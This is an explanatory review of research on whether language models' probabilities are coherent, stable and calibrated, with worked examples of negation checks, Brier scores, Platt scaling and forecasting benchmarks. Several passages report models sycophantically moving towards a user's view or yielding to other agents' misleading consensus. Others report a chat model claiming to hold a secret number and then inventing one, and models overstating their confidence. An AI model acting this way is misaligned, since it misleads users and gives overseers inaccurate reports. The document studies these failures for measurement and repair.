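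The main experiment had 840 sessions per model. Each model first solved a similar problem about a pilot and a flight attendant and did some unrelated tasks. It then read that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and that a "Person X" considered the man more likely to be a doctor. The typical rating of this statement was 3 or 4 for humans, 2 for GPT-4o and 1 for Claude, on scales from 1 to 7 for how fair, just, accurate and intelligent it was. Claude rated it 1 for fairness and justness in every session.

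Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, but the models' own likelihoods partly justify it. If nurses never perform surgery, the man and the woman are both certainly doctors, and Person X is wrong to think one more likely to be a doctor than the other. If 60% of doctors and 2% of nurses perform surgery, performing surgery multiplies the odds of being a doctor by 30. The man's probability then rises from 67% to about 98% and the woman's from 33% to about 94%, so Person X is right, but the difference is only a few points. The models' own numbers can therefore lead to a low accuracy rating. A fairer test would use an activity that both doctors and nurses perform, such as CPR, which Cao and colleagues included in one of their experiments on people.

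This defence doesn't explain why Claude gave the statement the most unfair rating possible, or how it divided money in a related pilot experiment, where the models had an imaginary sum to share with Person X. Claude typically gave 15 cents to a Person X who thought the man and woman equally likely to be doctors, and nothing to one who thought the man more likely to be one. GPT-4o gave about 15 cents in both cases, despite its low ratings. The two models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

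## Do a model's probabilities agree with each other and stay put without new evidence?

A researcher can test a model's probabilities without knowing the right answers by checking whether they are consistent with each other and whether they change without new evidence. Recent models come close to passing the simplest checks, such as whether the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to one. They do worse when related questions depend on something the model has to infer. Their answers also shift in response to things that aren't evidence, including their own earlier answers and a user's insistence, although most experiments on these shifts used models from 2024 and 2025.

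### Checks that need no right answer

Tests can check a model's probabilities against many rules that follow from the probability axioms. The probabilities in each row below break one of these rules, whatever the truth is.

| Relation | Rule | Probabilities that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.7 and 0.6 |
| Exhaustive options | If exactly one of A, B and C is true, P(A) + P(B) + P(C) = 1 | 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 |
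| Subset | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.4 for a win by ten points, 0.3 for a win |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.8 for A, 0.7 for B, 0.4 for both |
| Conditional times marginal | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.5 × 0.6, but 0.4 for both |

*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024), an early test of this kind, found that language models often broke such rules, and in the same systematic ways as people. The paper draws a parallel with the Bayesian Sampler, a theory that people judge a probability by bringing a few instances to mind and combining the count with a prior centred on one half. With a uniform prior, this calculation is the same as the coin formula.

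Suppose someone imagines four cases to judge an event whose true probability is 1/3. Their average estimate is (1 + 4/3) / 6, or 0.39. On average, the estimates for three mutually exclusive events of this kind then sum to 1.17, although those for a claim and its negation still sum to 1. The theory also fits Zhu and Griffiths' second finding, that a model's repeated estimates for the same event varied most for mid-range probabilities and least near 0 and 1, as counts from a small sample would.

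### Jev and Qwen on the same questions

The 480 pairs on which Qwen's two readouts erred in opposite directions come from a comparison with Jev, the typed-decision model. Li and colleagues used 160 items, each with three labels of which exactly one applies. In 100 items, one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the other 60, passages from a medical paper support a positive, negative or inconclusive answer to a research question. For each label, they asked whether it applies, whether it does not apply, and whether one of the other two applies. They also asked a tenth question about each item, which was to choose among all three labels.

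| Negation pairs | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Pairs more than 0.1 away from 1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Above 0.5 for both statements | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Below 0.5 for both statements | 1 | 196 | 10 |

The last two rows matter for any program that acts on a threshold. Suppose a program accepts every statement with a probability above 0.5, and a model gives 0.58 to "the passages support the treatment" and 0.55 to "the passages do not support the treatment". The program accepts both, which is never correct at a threshold of 0.5 or more, and its action depends on which question the programmer wrote. Rejecting both can be correct at a higher threshold such as 0.8, since coherent probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 both fall below it.

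Li and colleagues checked several less interesting possible explanations for Jev's lead over Qwen. A system that answers near 0 or 1 has little room for error, so they compared the two on the 253 pairs where both gave the original statement a similar probability. Jev's error there was 0.028 and Qwen's first-token error was 0.257, so the gap was as large as before. They used two readouts for Qwen in case the result depended more on the readout than on the model, and Jev did better on average than either. They also asked Jev every question twice. The random differences between its repeated answers would produce an error of only about 0.013 in a coherent system, a fifth of the error they found. Removing the labels whose negation is a double negative, such as "not contradiction", widened the gap.

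The study doesn't control for paraphrase. "Not X" and "either Y or Z" describe the same event here, yet Jev's answers to the two wordings differed by 0.060 on average, about as much as its negation error, so part of that error may come from a general sensitivity to wording. Li and colleagues also ran Qwen without its reasoning mode, so the comparison doesn't cover language models at their best.

Jev did worse with three options than with two. Its probabilities for the three labels summed to 1.14 on average, and exceeded 1 on 159 of the 160 items. Single labels averaged 0.380, where coherence requires 1/3, and "either of the other two" averaged 0.624, where coherence requires 2/3. Both averages are too close to one half, as the sampling theory would predict. But the theory would not predict the average for "not X", which was 0.674, almost exactly the required 2/3. Li and colleagues could not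 identify a cause because Jev's design is secret.

Users can avoid the excess by asking Jev to choose among the labels, because its probabilities for a choice question always sum to one. But they can't use the same threshold for both kinds of question, because the yes/no probability and the choice probability for the same label differed by 0.09 on average.

### Forecasts as betting prices

For events that have not happened yet, coherence may be the only test available. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built ten checks, which cover every rule in the first table except the one for exhaustive options, and measured violations in money. They treated each forecast as a price offered by an automated market maker and calculated the profit that a trader could guarantee. If p is the forecast for a claim and q the forecast for its negation,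 the profit is

−2 × log( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

Forecasts of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation give a profit of 0.010, which the researchers used as the threshold for a violation. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also have a sum that differs from 1 by 0.1, but they give a profit of 0.057 because the formula gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from forecasting sites.

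Paleka and colleagues then tested whether consistency predicts accuracy. Across the models, violations of the conditional-times-marginal rule had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so passing this check, the easiest one, was little evidence of accuracy. The sample of models was small, and a stronger model may simply be both more consistent and more accurate.

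Separate checks can miss an inconsistency that involves many forecasts at once. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, therefore searched for the most profitable combination of bets against a whole set. They gave 15 models 60 days of a stock's returns and asked, in separate sessions, about 14 overlapping ranges for the next day's return. In one case, a model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 to the two combined. A trader who buys a third of a unit of each narrow range and sells a third of a unit of the wide one makes

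(0.8167 − 0.4000 − 0.3833) / 3 ≈ 0.011

per unit staked, whatever the stock does. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, a hundredfold spread. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

Small changes to the prompt had large effects on the coherence of GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities. Adding a table of how often past returns fell in each range improved coherence, while adding a news headline about the company or instructions on how to forecast made it markedly worse. Adding details irrelevant to returns could increase the guaranteed profit tenfold.

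### GPT-5, people and the newest models

GPT-5's probabilities agreed with each other much better than people's did in a study of judgments about the 2020 US election. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, gave it the same 78 questions that 553 Americans had answered before the vote, such as how likely Biden was to win Ohio, or both Ohio and Missouri. In each run, GPT-5 answered as a person with the age, gender, education and home state of one participant. When people's probabilities for Trump and Biden winning the same state were added together, the total differed from 1 by 0.248 on average, compared with 0.00004 for GPT-5. People rated a conjunction as more likely than one of its parts in 58.5% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in 18.8%.

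The near-perfect sums are less impressive than they look because GPT-5 could see its previous seven answers. The six questions about single states came first, so it could see its forecast for Trump when it gave the one for Biden, or the reverse. Filbry and colleagues found far more violations across conversations than within one. The conjunction result is harder to explain by access to earlier answers, because GPT-5 could no longer see the single-state answers when it reached most of the conjunction questions.

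Tests in separate conversations on newer models give a less flattering but still favourable picture. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models on the law of total probability, which says that a direct answer must equal the average over the possible cases. Suppose a model reads a news source's record and gives a 70% chance that the source is careful. It then gives the source's latest report a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and 50% if it is careless. Its direct answer for the report should be

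0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 missed this kind of target by 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had errors two to three times as large in log odds, and Claude Haiku 5.5's errors were larger still. All seven models were nearly exact when the prompt gave every number in a simple problem. Their errors grew when the prompt gave only verbal descriptions, such as "usually", or when the claim combined several linked facts.

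Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate random variation from lasting disagreement. Gemini and GLM had the same average error, but GLM's errors mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would remove much of the error. Gemini's errors persisted across wordings, so asking again would not help. Longer reasoning didn't bring more coherence. The two most coherent models used about 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while Grok 4.7 used about 7,200.

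### Answers that move when a model sees its own answers

A model's earlier answers contain no new evidence about the world. If it answers the same question many times in a row, the martingale property requires its average probability for each option to stay where it began. *From Drift to Coherence* tested this with Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Steady averages don't prove that the martingale property holds, since individual runs could still move in predictable ways that cancel out.

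The paper proposes two ways to reduce drift. The first is to sample a few answers in separate conversations and put them in the prompt before the series begins. Five such answers removed most of the early drift. The second is to fine-tune the model with a penalty for drifting, so that users don't need the extra answers. The paper reports that both methods substantially reduce drift without lowering accuracy.

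### A secret that was never chosen

Games with a hidden answer are another way to test stability. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a model ten numbers, told it to pick one secretly, and had a second model question it as in 20 Questions. After each turn, they copied the conversation and asked in the copy which number the model had picked. GPT-4o's answer changed on 43% of turns, and on 23% when the choices were named things instead of numbers. The other three models also changed their answer at least once in nearly every game. Turning on reasoning made DeepSeek-V3.1 less stable with numbers but more stable with named things.

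A model told to choose something secretly may never have picked anything, so its later answer may not be a change. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that after such an instruction, every run with the same transcript is in the same state, so the model has no particular choice to recall later. When the researchers wrote a choice into the model's context, the model gave that choice about 99.9% of the probability.

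A model with no fixed choice could still play coherently by spreading its probability evenly across the numbers that fit its answers so far. If it answers "yes" to "Is it even?" and five of the ten numbers are even, the probability of each of those five rises from 10% to 20%. The most likely number may well change then, and Luo and colleagues would count this as drift even though the update is correct. Their test shows that the models had no fixed choice, but it doesn't show that the models' probabilities were incoherent.

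*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) provides better evidence of incoherence. It reports tests in which a model that claims to have thought of a number is asked whether the number is 1, whether it is 2, and so on. The rates of "yes" over all the numbers should sum to one, but they did not. When the models said "yes", they favoured seven, as people do.

This can spoil a real game. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026) reports that ChatGPT claimed to have a secret number in all five test games, but in four of them it made one up when asked to reveal it. The paper fixes this by storing the number outside the model, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Luo and colleagues instead tried to train a Qwen 2.5 model to keep its probabilities stable, by penalising any move away from its first distribution over the numbers. The share of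 turns with a change fell from 37% to 14%, but about 95% of games still had at least one change.

### Reasoning that ends where it began

The martingale property also applies to reasoning. If a model's first impression reliably predicts which way its reasoning will move it, the model should have made that move at the start. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a measure. A second language model reads the text and estimates how strongly the first model believes a claim before and after reasoning. The researchers then fit a straight line across many questions:

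change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score, and it should be zero. If M is 0.1 and the constant is −0.05, a model that starts at 80% moves to 83% on average, and one that starts at 20% moves to 17%. He et al. call this belief entrenchment, because the reasoning pushes the model further towards the side it already favoured.

They tested six models with three kinds of instruction on three tasks: forecasting events, judging contested opinions from a Reddit forum, and deciding whether to accept research papers. The score was positive in 51 of the 54 set-ups in which a model reasoned step by step. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. These figures are per reasoning step, so the effect can build up over a long answer. Telling a model to think critically hardly helped, with an average score of 0.072 compared with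 0.075 without instruction. When two copies of a model debated a forecast, none of the 18 scores differed clearly from zero, although the debate estimates were less precise.

A positive score can reflect a useful correction. A model that starts at 60% on claims that are true 80% of the time should become more confident as it reasons. But in forecasting, set-ups with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores, whereas useful corrections would have improved them. For the research papers, He and colleagues found no such link, which they attribute to noise in the decisions used as the right answers.

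### When the user insists

A user's opinion can be evidence. Suppose a model gives a 50% probability that a contract clause is enforceable, and the user then says it is. If such users say so 80% of the time when a clause is enforceable and 20% of the time when it isn't, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 4, which raises the probability to 80%. If the user would probably have said so anyway, 90% of the time when the clause is enforceable and 60% of the time when it isn't, the factor is 1.5 and the probability rises to only 60%. If the user then repeats the claim without giving a reason, and would have done so whether or not it was true, the factor is 1 and the probability shouldn't change.

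An experiment that only counts how often a model changes its answer can't distinguish these cases. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) examined 300 five-turn conversations and found that the model kept the same verdict throughout in only 31.5% of them. The model typically moved from a neutral position towards the user's side. Some of these changes may have been reasonable responses to the user's arguments.

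*BASIL* separates sycophancy from a response to evidence by changing who holds an opinion. The model estimates a probability from the evidence alone, then with an unnamed person's opinion added, and then with the same opinion presented as the user's. In an invented example, the three answers are 50%, 58% and 70%. The first 8 points could be a response to the opinion as evidence. The other 12 come only from attributing the opinion to the user, and *BASIL* counts these as sycophancy.

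*BASIL* also compares each answer with the posterior implied by the model's own prior and likelihoods. Suppose that posterior is 65%. The model's answer of 50% when no opinion is given is then 15 points too low, while its answer of 70% when the user gives an opinion is only 5 points too high. Here sycophancy happens to reduce the error because it offsets the model's tendency to update too little. The paper found clear sycophantic shifts across three tasks, including judging whether an action is moral. When models already updated too much, these shifts made most of them significantly less consistent with Bayes' rule.

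The control is imperfect because users often know more about their own contract, illness or quarrel than an unnamed stranger does. When they do, it is correct to give their opinion more weight. A stronger test would state how reliable each person is.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) suggests that a sycophantic model uses its ordinary process for taking in information but gives the user's position too much weight. Models that deferred more to users also deferred more to other sources in the prompt, interventions that changed one kind of deference also changed the other, and both used overlapping weights in the network. If this explanation is right, training a model only to resist users might also make it ignore good documents.

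*BASIL*'s three repairs instead aim to make the model update by the right amount. One corrects the model's priors against known outcomes and then adjusts the posteriors to match, because correcting the priors alone could make the model less consistent. The other two fine-tune the model towards the posterior that Bayes' rule gives from its own probabilities. The paper reports that the correction significantly reduced departures from Bayes' rule, and that the fine-tuning reduced both these departures and sycophancy.

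A model that gives the same answer every time can still change it under such pressure. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 samples. With misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong name, its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. Models were more likely to keep their correct answers when they knew related facts. For a Qwen 2.5 model under pressure from other agents, accuracy fell by 16 points on the questions where its related knowledge was strongest and by 26 where it was weakest. Training a model to give the same answer in different contexts made newly learned facts about 30% less brittle.

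### Can coherence be bought?

A program can make incoherent probabilities coherent without any information about the subject. Paleka and colleagues built one called ArbitrageForecaster. It takes a question, generates related ones such as its negation, and collects a model's forecasts for all of them. It then replaces these forecasts with the coherent set that a trader would use to bet against them. With GPT-4o-mini, it reduced violations of the coherence rules it used, but did not reliably reduce violations of other rules or make the forecasts more accurate.

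This is compatible with the argument from accuracy. An incoherent set of forecasts always has a coherent replacement with a lower total squared error, but individual forecasts in the set can get worse. In the earlier example with two events, the forecast for the first moved from 0.6 to 0.55, which is worse if that event happens, so someone who needs only that forecast has no guarantee of a better one.

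A model can pass coherence checks with uninformative answers. Li and colleagues note that answering 1/3 to every question about a single label and 2/3 to every question about its complement would satisfy all their rules. A forecaster that always says 50% passes the negation check, and one that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% passes every check that Andrews and Sarkar could devise. Calibration cannot replace a coherence test, because it can improve while coherence gets worse. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), drawing more samples per question lowered the calibration error while answers to questions with the same meaning disagreed more often.

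Large inconsistencies are still a useful warning that a model's answers may be inaccurate. Within each of the seven models Potash tested, answers that clearly broke the law of total probability were about 2 to 5 times as far from the truth as those that satisfied it. This is partly arithmetic, because if two ways of getting the same probability give different answers, at least one must be wrong. The link between coherence and accuracy could weaken if developers trained models to pass these checks. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model might learn to satisfy the rules without forecasting any better, and suggest having an adversary keep generating new checks that the model is likely to fail.

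## Are models' probabilities calibrated, about their own answers and about future events?

Coherent probabilities can still be wrong about the world, so researchers also compare models' probabilities with what turns out to be true. Many current models overestimate the chance that their own answers are right, although they usually give right answers higher probabilities than wrong ones. On questions about future events, the best AI systems now score about as well as top human forecasters, but critics dispute how much of this performance comes from the systems' own judgement.

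### Measuring calibration with ten forecasts

Suppose a model has made ten forecasts and the outcomes are now known.

| Forecast | Events | Happened | Observed frequency | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 15 points too high |
| 60% | 2 | 2 | 100% | 40 points too low |
| 20% | 4 | 0 | 0% | 20 points too high |

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency against the forecast. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here the points for 90% and 20% lie below the diagonal because those forecasts were too high, and the point for 60% lies above it because that forecast was too low. Real forecasts take many values, so researchers usually sort them into bins, such as 80% to 90%, and plot one point per bin. The ICLR blog post *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* stresses that such a plot describes averages over many cases,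 not any single prediction.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between forecast and frequency, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. With one bin per row of the table, it is

0.4 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.22

The ECE depends on how the forecasts are binned. With two bins, split at 50%, the upper bin holds six forecasts that average 80%, and five of those six events happened (83%). The errors at 90% and 60% almost cancel, and the ECE falls to 0.10. With a single bin it is 0.06. If the ten forecasts had differed slightly and each had its own bin, the ECE would be about 0.28, because a single event either happens or doesn't, so its outcome can't match a forecast of 90%.

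Chance also adds to the measured error. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 70% to each of 20 independent claims, the share that are true will differ from 70% by about 8 percentage points on average. Published studies use from five to fifteen bins and very different sample sizes, so their ECE figures are hard to compare.

The Brier score needs no bins. For the ten forecasts it is 0.132. The refinement score in Foster and Hart's weather example equals base-rate uncertainty minus resolution, so the Brier score has three parts:

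Brier score = calibration − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

- Calibration is the average squared gap between forecast and frequency: 0.4 × 0.15² + 0.2 × 0.40² + 0.4 × 0.20² = 0.057.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, which is 50% here: 0.4 × 0.25² + 0.2 × 0.50² + 0.4 × 0.50² = 0.175.
- Base-rate uncertainty is the score of someone who always forecasts the overall frequency: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

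Resolution is subtracted because a good forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. The decomposition is exact only if all the forecasts in each group are identical.

Another common measure, AUROC, measures only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that didn't, with ties counting as half. Random forecasts give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The ten forecasts give 0.86, and halving them all would leave that figure unchanged but make the calibration much worse.

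### How well models judge their own answers

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported that language models could give well-calibrated probabilities for their own answers when asked in a suitable way. A year later, Tian and colleagues found that chat models' stated percentages were often better calibrated than their token probabilities. This was convenient for outside researchers, who often can't see the token probabilities of commercial models.

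ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models chose one of four options and stated the probability that they were right. A quarter of the questions concerned facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guesses at random and says 25% every time gets a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, while five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

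ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also rewards accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% of the questions right. If it had stated 82.7% every time, it would have scored 0.143, so its varying probabilities reduced the score by 28%. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got only 70.5% right but scored 0.105. Always stating 70.5% would have given 0.208, so the volunteer's probabilities halved the score. The best models matched the volunteer's Brier score, but in Gemini's case this was largely because it knew more answers.

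Some newer models are still very overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested AI agents on question answering. On the simpler items, GPT-5.6-sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90 or more. Its confidence in these answers averaged 98.5, but only 83% of them were right. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the simpler items and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on proofs and found the lowest calibration errors, 0.12 to 0.13, in GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 was off by less than one percentage point when it chose the highest confidence level, so a model can be well calibrated at some confidence levels despite a sizeable average error.

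Models do much worse at predicting whether they can solve open research problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, with a probability for each. The model then worked on all of them for about three weeks. The researchers excluded conjectures that someone had already settled or that had no clear statement. The model's probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 of the remaining 87, but it solved nine.

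| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The Brier score was 0.351. These bands give a calibration term of about 0.267, a resolution term of 0.010 and a base-rate uncertainty of 0.093. A constant forecast of 10% would have scored 0.093, far better than the model. The model's probabilities were still somewhat useful for ranking the conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70. But several of the nine solutions used the same argument, so the evidence for the ranking comes from very few independent successes.

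The model probably looks more overconfident than it is because of how it chose the conjectures. If its estimates are partly random, a list of conjectures with high estimates will contain many that it happened to overrate. The experiment can't show how large this effect was, because the model left out everything it rated below 50%.

### Why grading can produce confident errors

In 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues argued that the usual way of grading models teaches them to guess. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Developers who train and select models on these scores will favour models that answer every question, even when the answer is probably wrong.

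Kalai and colleagues proposed that tests should announce a confidence threshold t and deduct t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. For an answer with a probability p of being right, the expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is positive only when p is above t. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points. An answer with a 90% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6, and one with a 60% chance has an expected score of −0.6, so a model that is 60% sure does better to abstain.

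This argument explains why models answer when they should abstain, but it doesn't fully explain why they also state 98%. Ordinary exams ignore the stated percentage, so they reward neither honest percentages nor inflated ones. Models can also guess without being overconfident. The strongest models in ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test typically gave 25% when they guessed at the unknowable questions, and they were right somewhat more often than that. Inflated percentages need a further cause, such as human raters who prefer answers that sound sure. Developers can counter this by scoring the stated percentages with a proper scoring rule during training.

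### Accuracy on familiar subjects, consistency on new ones

A developer might try to fix overconfidence by training a model to predict its own accuracy. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, did this with ten small open models to find out what such training teaches. The models saw multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic and had to predict their accuracy before answering. A probe on the network's activations produced the prediction. For each question, the researchers compared it with two quantities:

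- accuracy, the probability the model gives to the correct option
- consistency, which is 1 − H / log M, where H is the entropy of the model's answers and M the number of options

Consistency is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly across the options and 1 when it puts all of it on one. If a model gives one of four options 97% and each of the others 1%, its consistency is 0.88 whichever option gets the 97%. Its accuracy is 97% if that option is correct and 1% if it is not.

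Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, confidence measured with a probe had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on topics excluded from the training data. Part of this large improvement may come from using a probe instead of the models' stated confidence.

The results behind the average also differed by subject. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training ones, one Qwen model's predictions correlated more with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). On medicine, where the test covered new specialities, the same model's predictions correlated more with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It gave high predictions for many medical questions on which it reliably chose the wrong option, and it never predicted an accuracy below the 25% expected from random guessing.

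Models trained on arithmetic made predictions that tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. Across 38,581 test questions, the predictions tracked accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less similar to the training data. The predictions also began to track consistency earlier in training than accuracy. When Yax and colleagues moved the probe to the middle of the network, its predictions still tracked consistency but largely stopped tracking accuracy.

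Their explanation is that a model can always detect how concentrated its own answers are, on any subject, but to estimate how often it is right about eye diseases, it needs to have seen its results on similar questions. Internally, a firmly held false belief may look the same as a true one. If so, calibration training can make a model appear well calibrated in tests on familiar subjects while its confident errors on new subjects go undetected. The experiment covered only small models answering without reasoning, so larger models that check their work may do better.

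Repeated sampling also measures consistency, so it too misses errors that a model repeats. It helps when the errors vary from sample to sample. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) studied an Apple model that runs on the user's device and whose stated confidence averages about 99%. Comparing five samples was the only method tested that reliably separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones on both trivia and arithmetic problems.

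When an error comes from missing information, a model's samples tend to give the same wrong answer. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) asked questions that depended on a word's special meaning in a particular setting, without giving the definition. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, disagreement across ten samples and stated confidence each had an AUROC of only 0.62 for detecting wrong answers. For common words with a new meaning, where the model had no reason to doubt the usual meaning, the AUROC of stated confidence fell to 0.46, slightly worse than chance.

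### Jev and the population of cases

TypeSafe AI advertises Jev's probabilities as calibrated. Almeida explains the term as "higher confidence means higher accuracy", but that describes ranking, not calibration. A model that gives 99% to claims that are true 60% of the time, and 90% to claims that are true 30% of the time, meets his description but is badly calibrated.

Molas objects that Jev gives every company the same probability for the same input. This matters because a model can be calibrated for one population of cases but not for another. Suppose half of the messages that company A receives are refund requests, but only 10% of company B's are. At both companies, a certain wording is four times as likely in a refund request as in any other message. Among messages with this wording, 80% are refund requests at company A and 31% at company B, so Jev's single probability can't be right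 for both.

Jev's probabilities may still be calibrated for a company whose messages resemble TypeSafe's training data, or on average over all customers. A company could also include its refund rate in the request, which would give Jev the information it needs. But Jev might not use that rate correctly, since it gave a fair coin a 92% chance of landing heads in the user's test.

Test results vary between tasks, as one would expect from Molas's argument. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, sent Jev 346,009 requests from 37 public datasets. They found that its probabilities for choice questions were well calibrated, but its yes/no probabilities needed tuned thresholds. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) cites a different task, on which asking a yes/no question about each option and rescaling the probabilities to sum to one gave much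 better calibration than asking a choice question. *Jev-IDS* (2026) cites a study of police crash reports that found calibration has to be checked for each model and task.

The need for tuned thresholds does not by itself show that a model's probabilities are miscalibrated. In one of the datasets, where the task was to detect unfair clauses in terms of service, moving the thresholds away from 50% raised Jev's F1 score from 0.50 to 0.75. F1 combines the share of flagged clauses that are unfair with the share of unfair clauses that are flagged, and the threshold that maximizes it is generally below 50% even when the probabilities are perfectly calibrated. A better test of calibration is to check whether about 30% of the clauses given a 30% probability of being unfair are in fact unfair.

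TypeSafe's own evidence doesn't include such a count. According to *TypedBench* (2026), the company compared Jev's answers with the average answer of two leading language models, not with the correct answers. If those models were overconfident, Jev could score well by being overconfident too. *TypedBench* also cites an independent test in which Jev's calibration error was about four times what chance alone would produce in a sample of that size.

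Users can correct some of these errors with their own data. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, asked Jev to sort customer messages into 77 categories. Answers that Jev gave a probability of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, but those it gave a probability between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time. Islam then fitted a single temperature on 50 labelled messages, which reduced the calibration error by a third. A temperature above 1 flattens a distribution without changing which category is most likely. For example, a temperature of 2 turns probabilities of 65%, 25% and 10% into 50%, 31% and 19%.

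Molas recommends Platt scaling for yes/no probabilities, which needs a few hundred labelled examples and adjusts the log odds:

new log odds = a × old log odds + b

The factor a corrects probabilities that are too extreme or too moderate, and b shifts them all up or down. If Jev's probabilities suit company A, company B can set a to 1 and b to −2.2, which turns 80% into 31%. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can fit any curve that never reverses the order of the probabilities, but it generally needs more data.

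Recalibration doesn't help a model distinguish cases better. If a model gives refund requests and complaints the same probability, Platt scaling will too. The correction also becomes outdated when the cases change. Google PAIR, a research group, illustrates this with a rain forecaster that loses its calibration when the weather becomes drier. Similarly, a company that starts selling in a new country would need newly labeled cases to recalibrate its model.

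### Parity with superforecasters

Questions about the future have an advantage over exam questions, because a model can't have memorised the answers. ForecastBench, a continuously updated benchmark, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Half of the 500 questions in each round are dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are market questions from forecasting platforms, such as whether a given month will be the warmest on record.

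In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. A test of whether it and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, so there is almost no evidence of a difference. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16, which is weaker support for parity because a modest real gap could produce such values in a limited sample.

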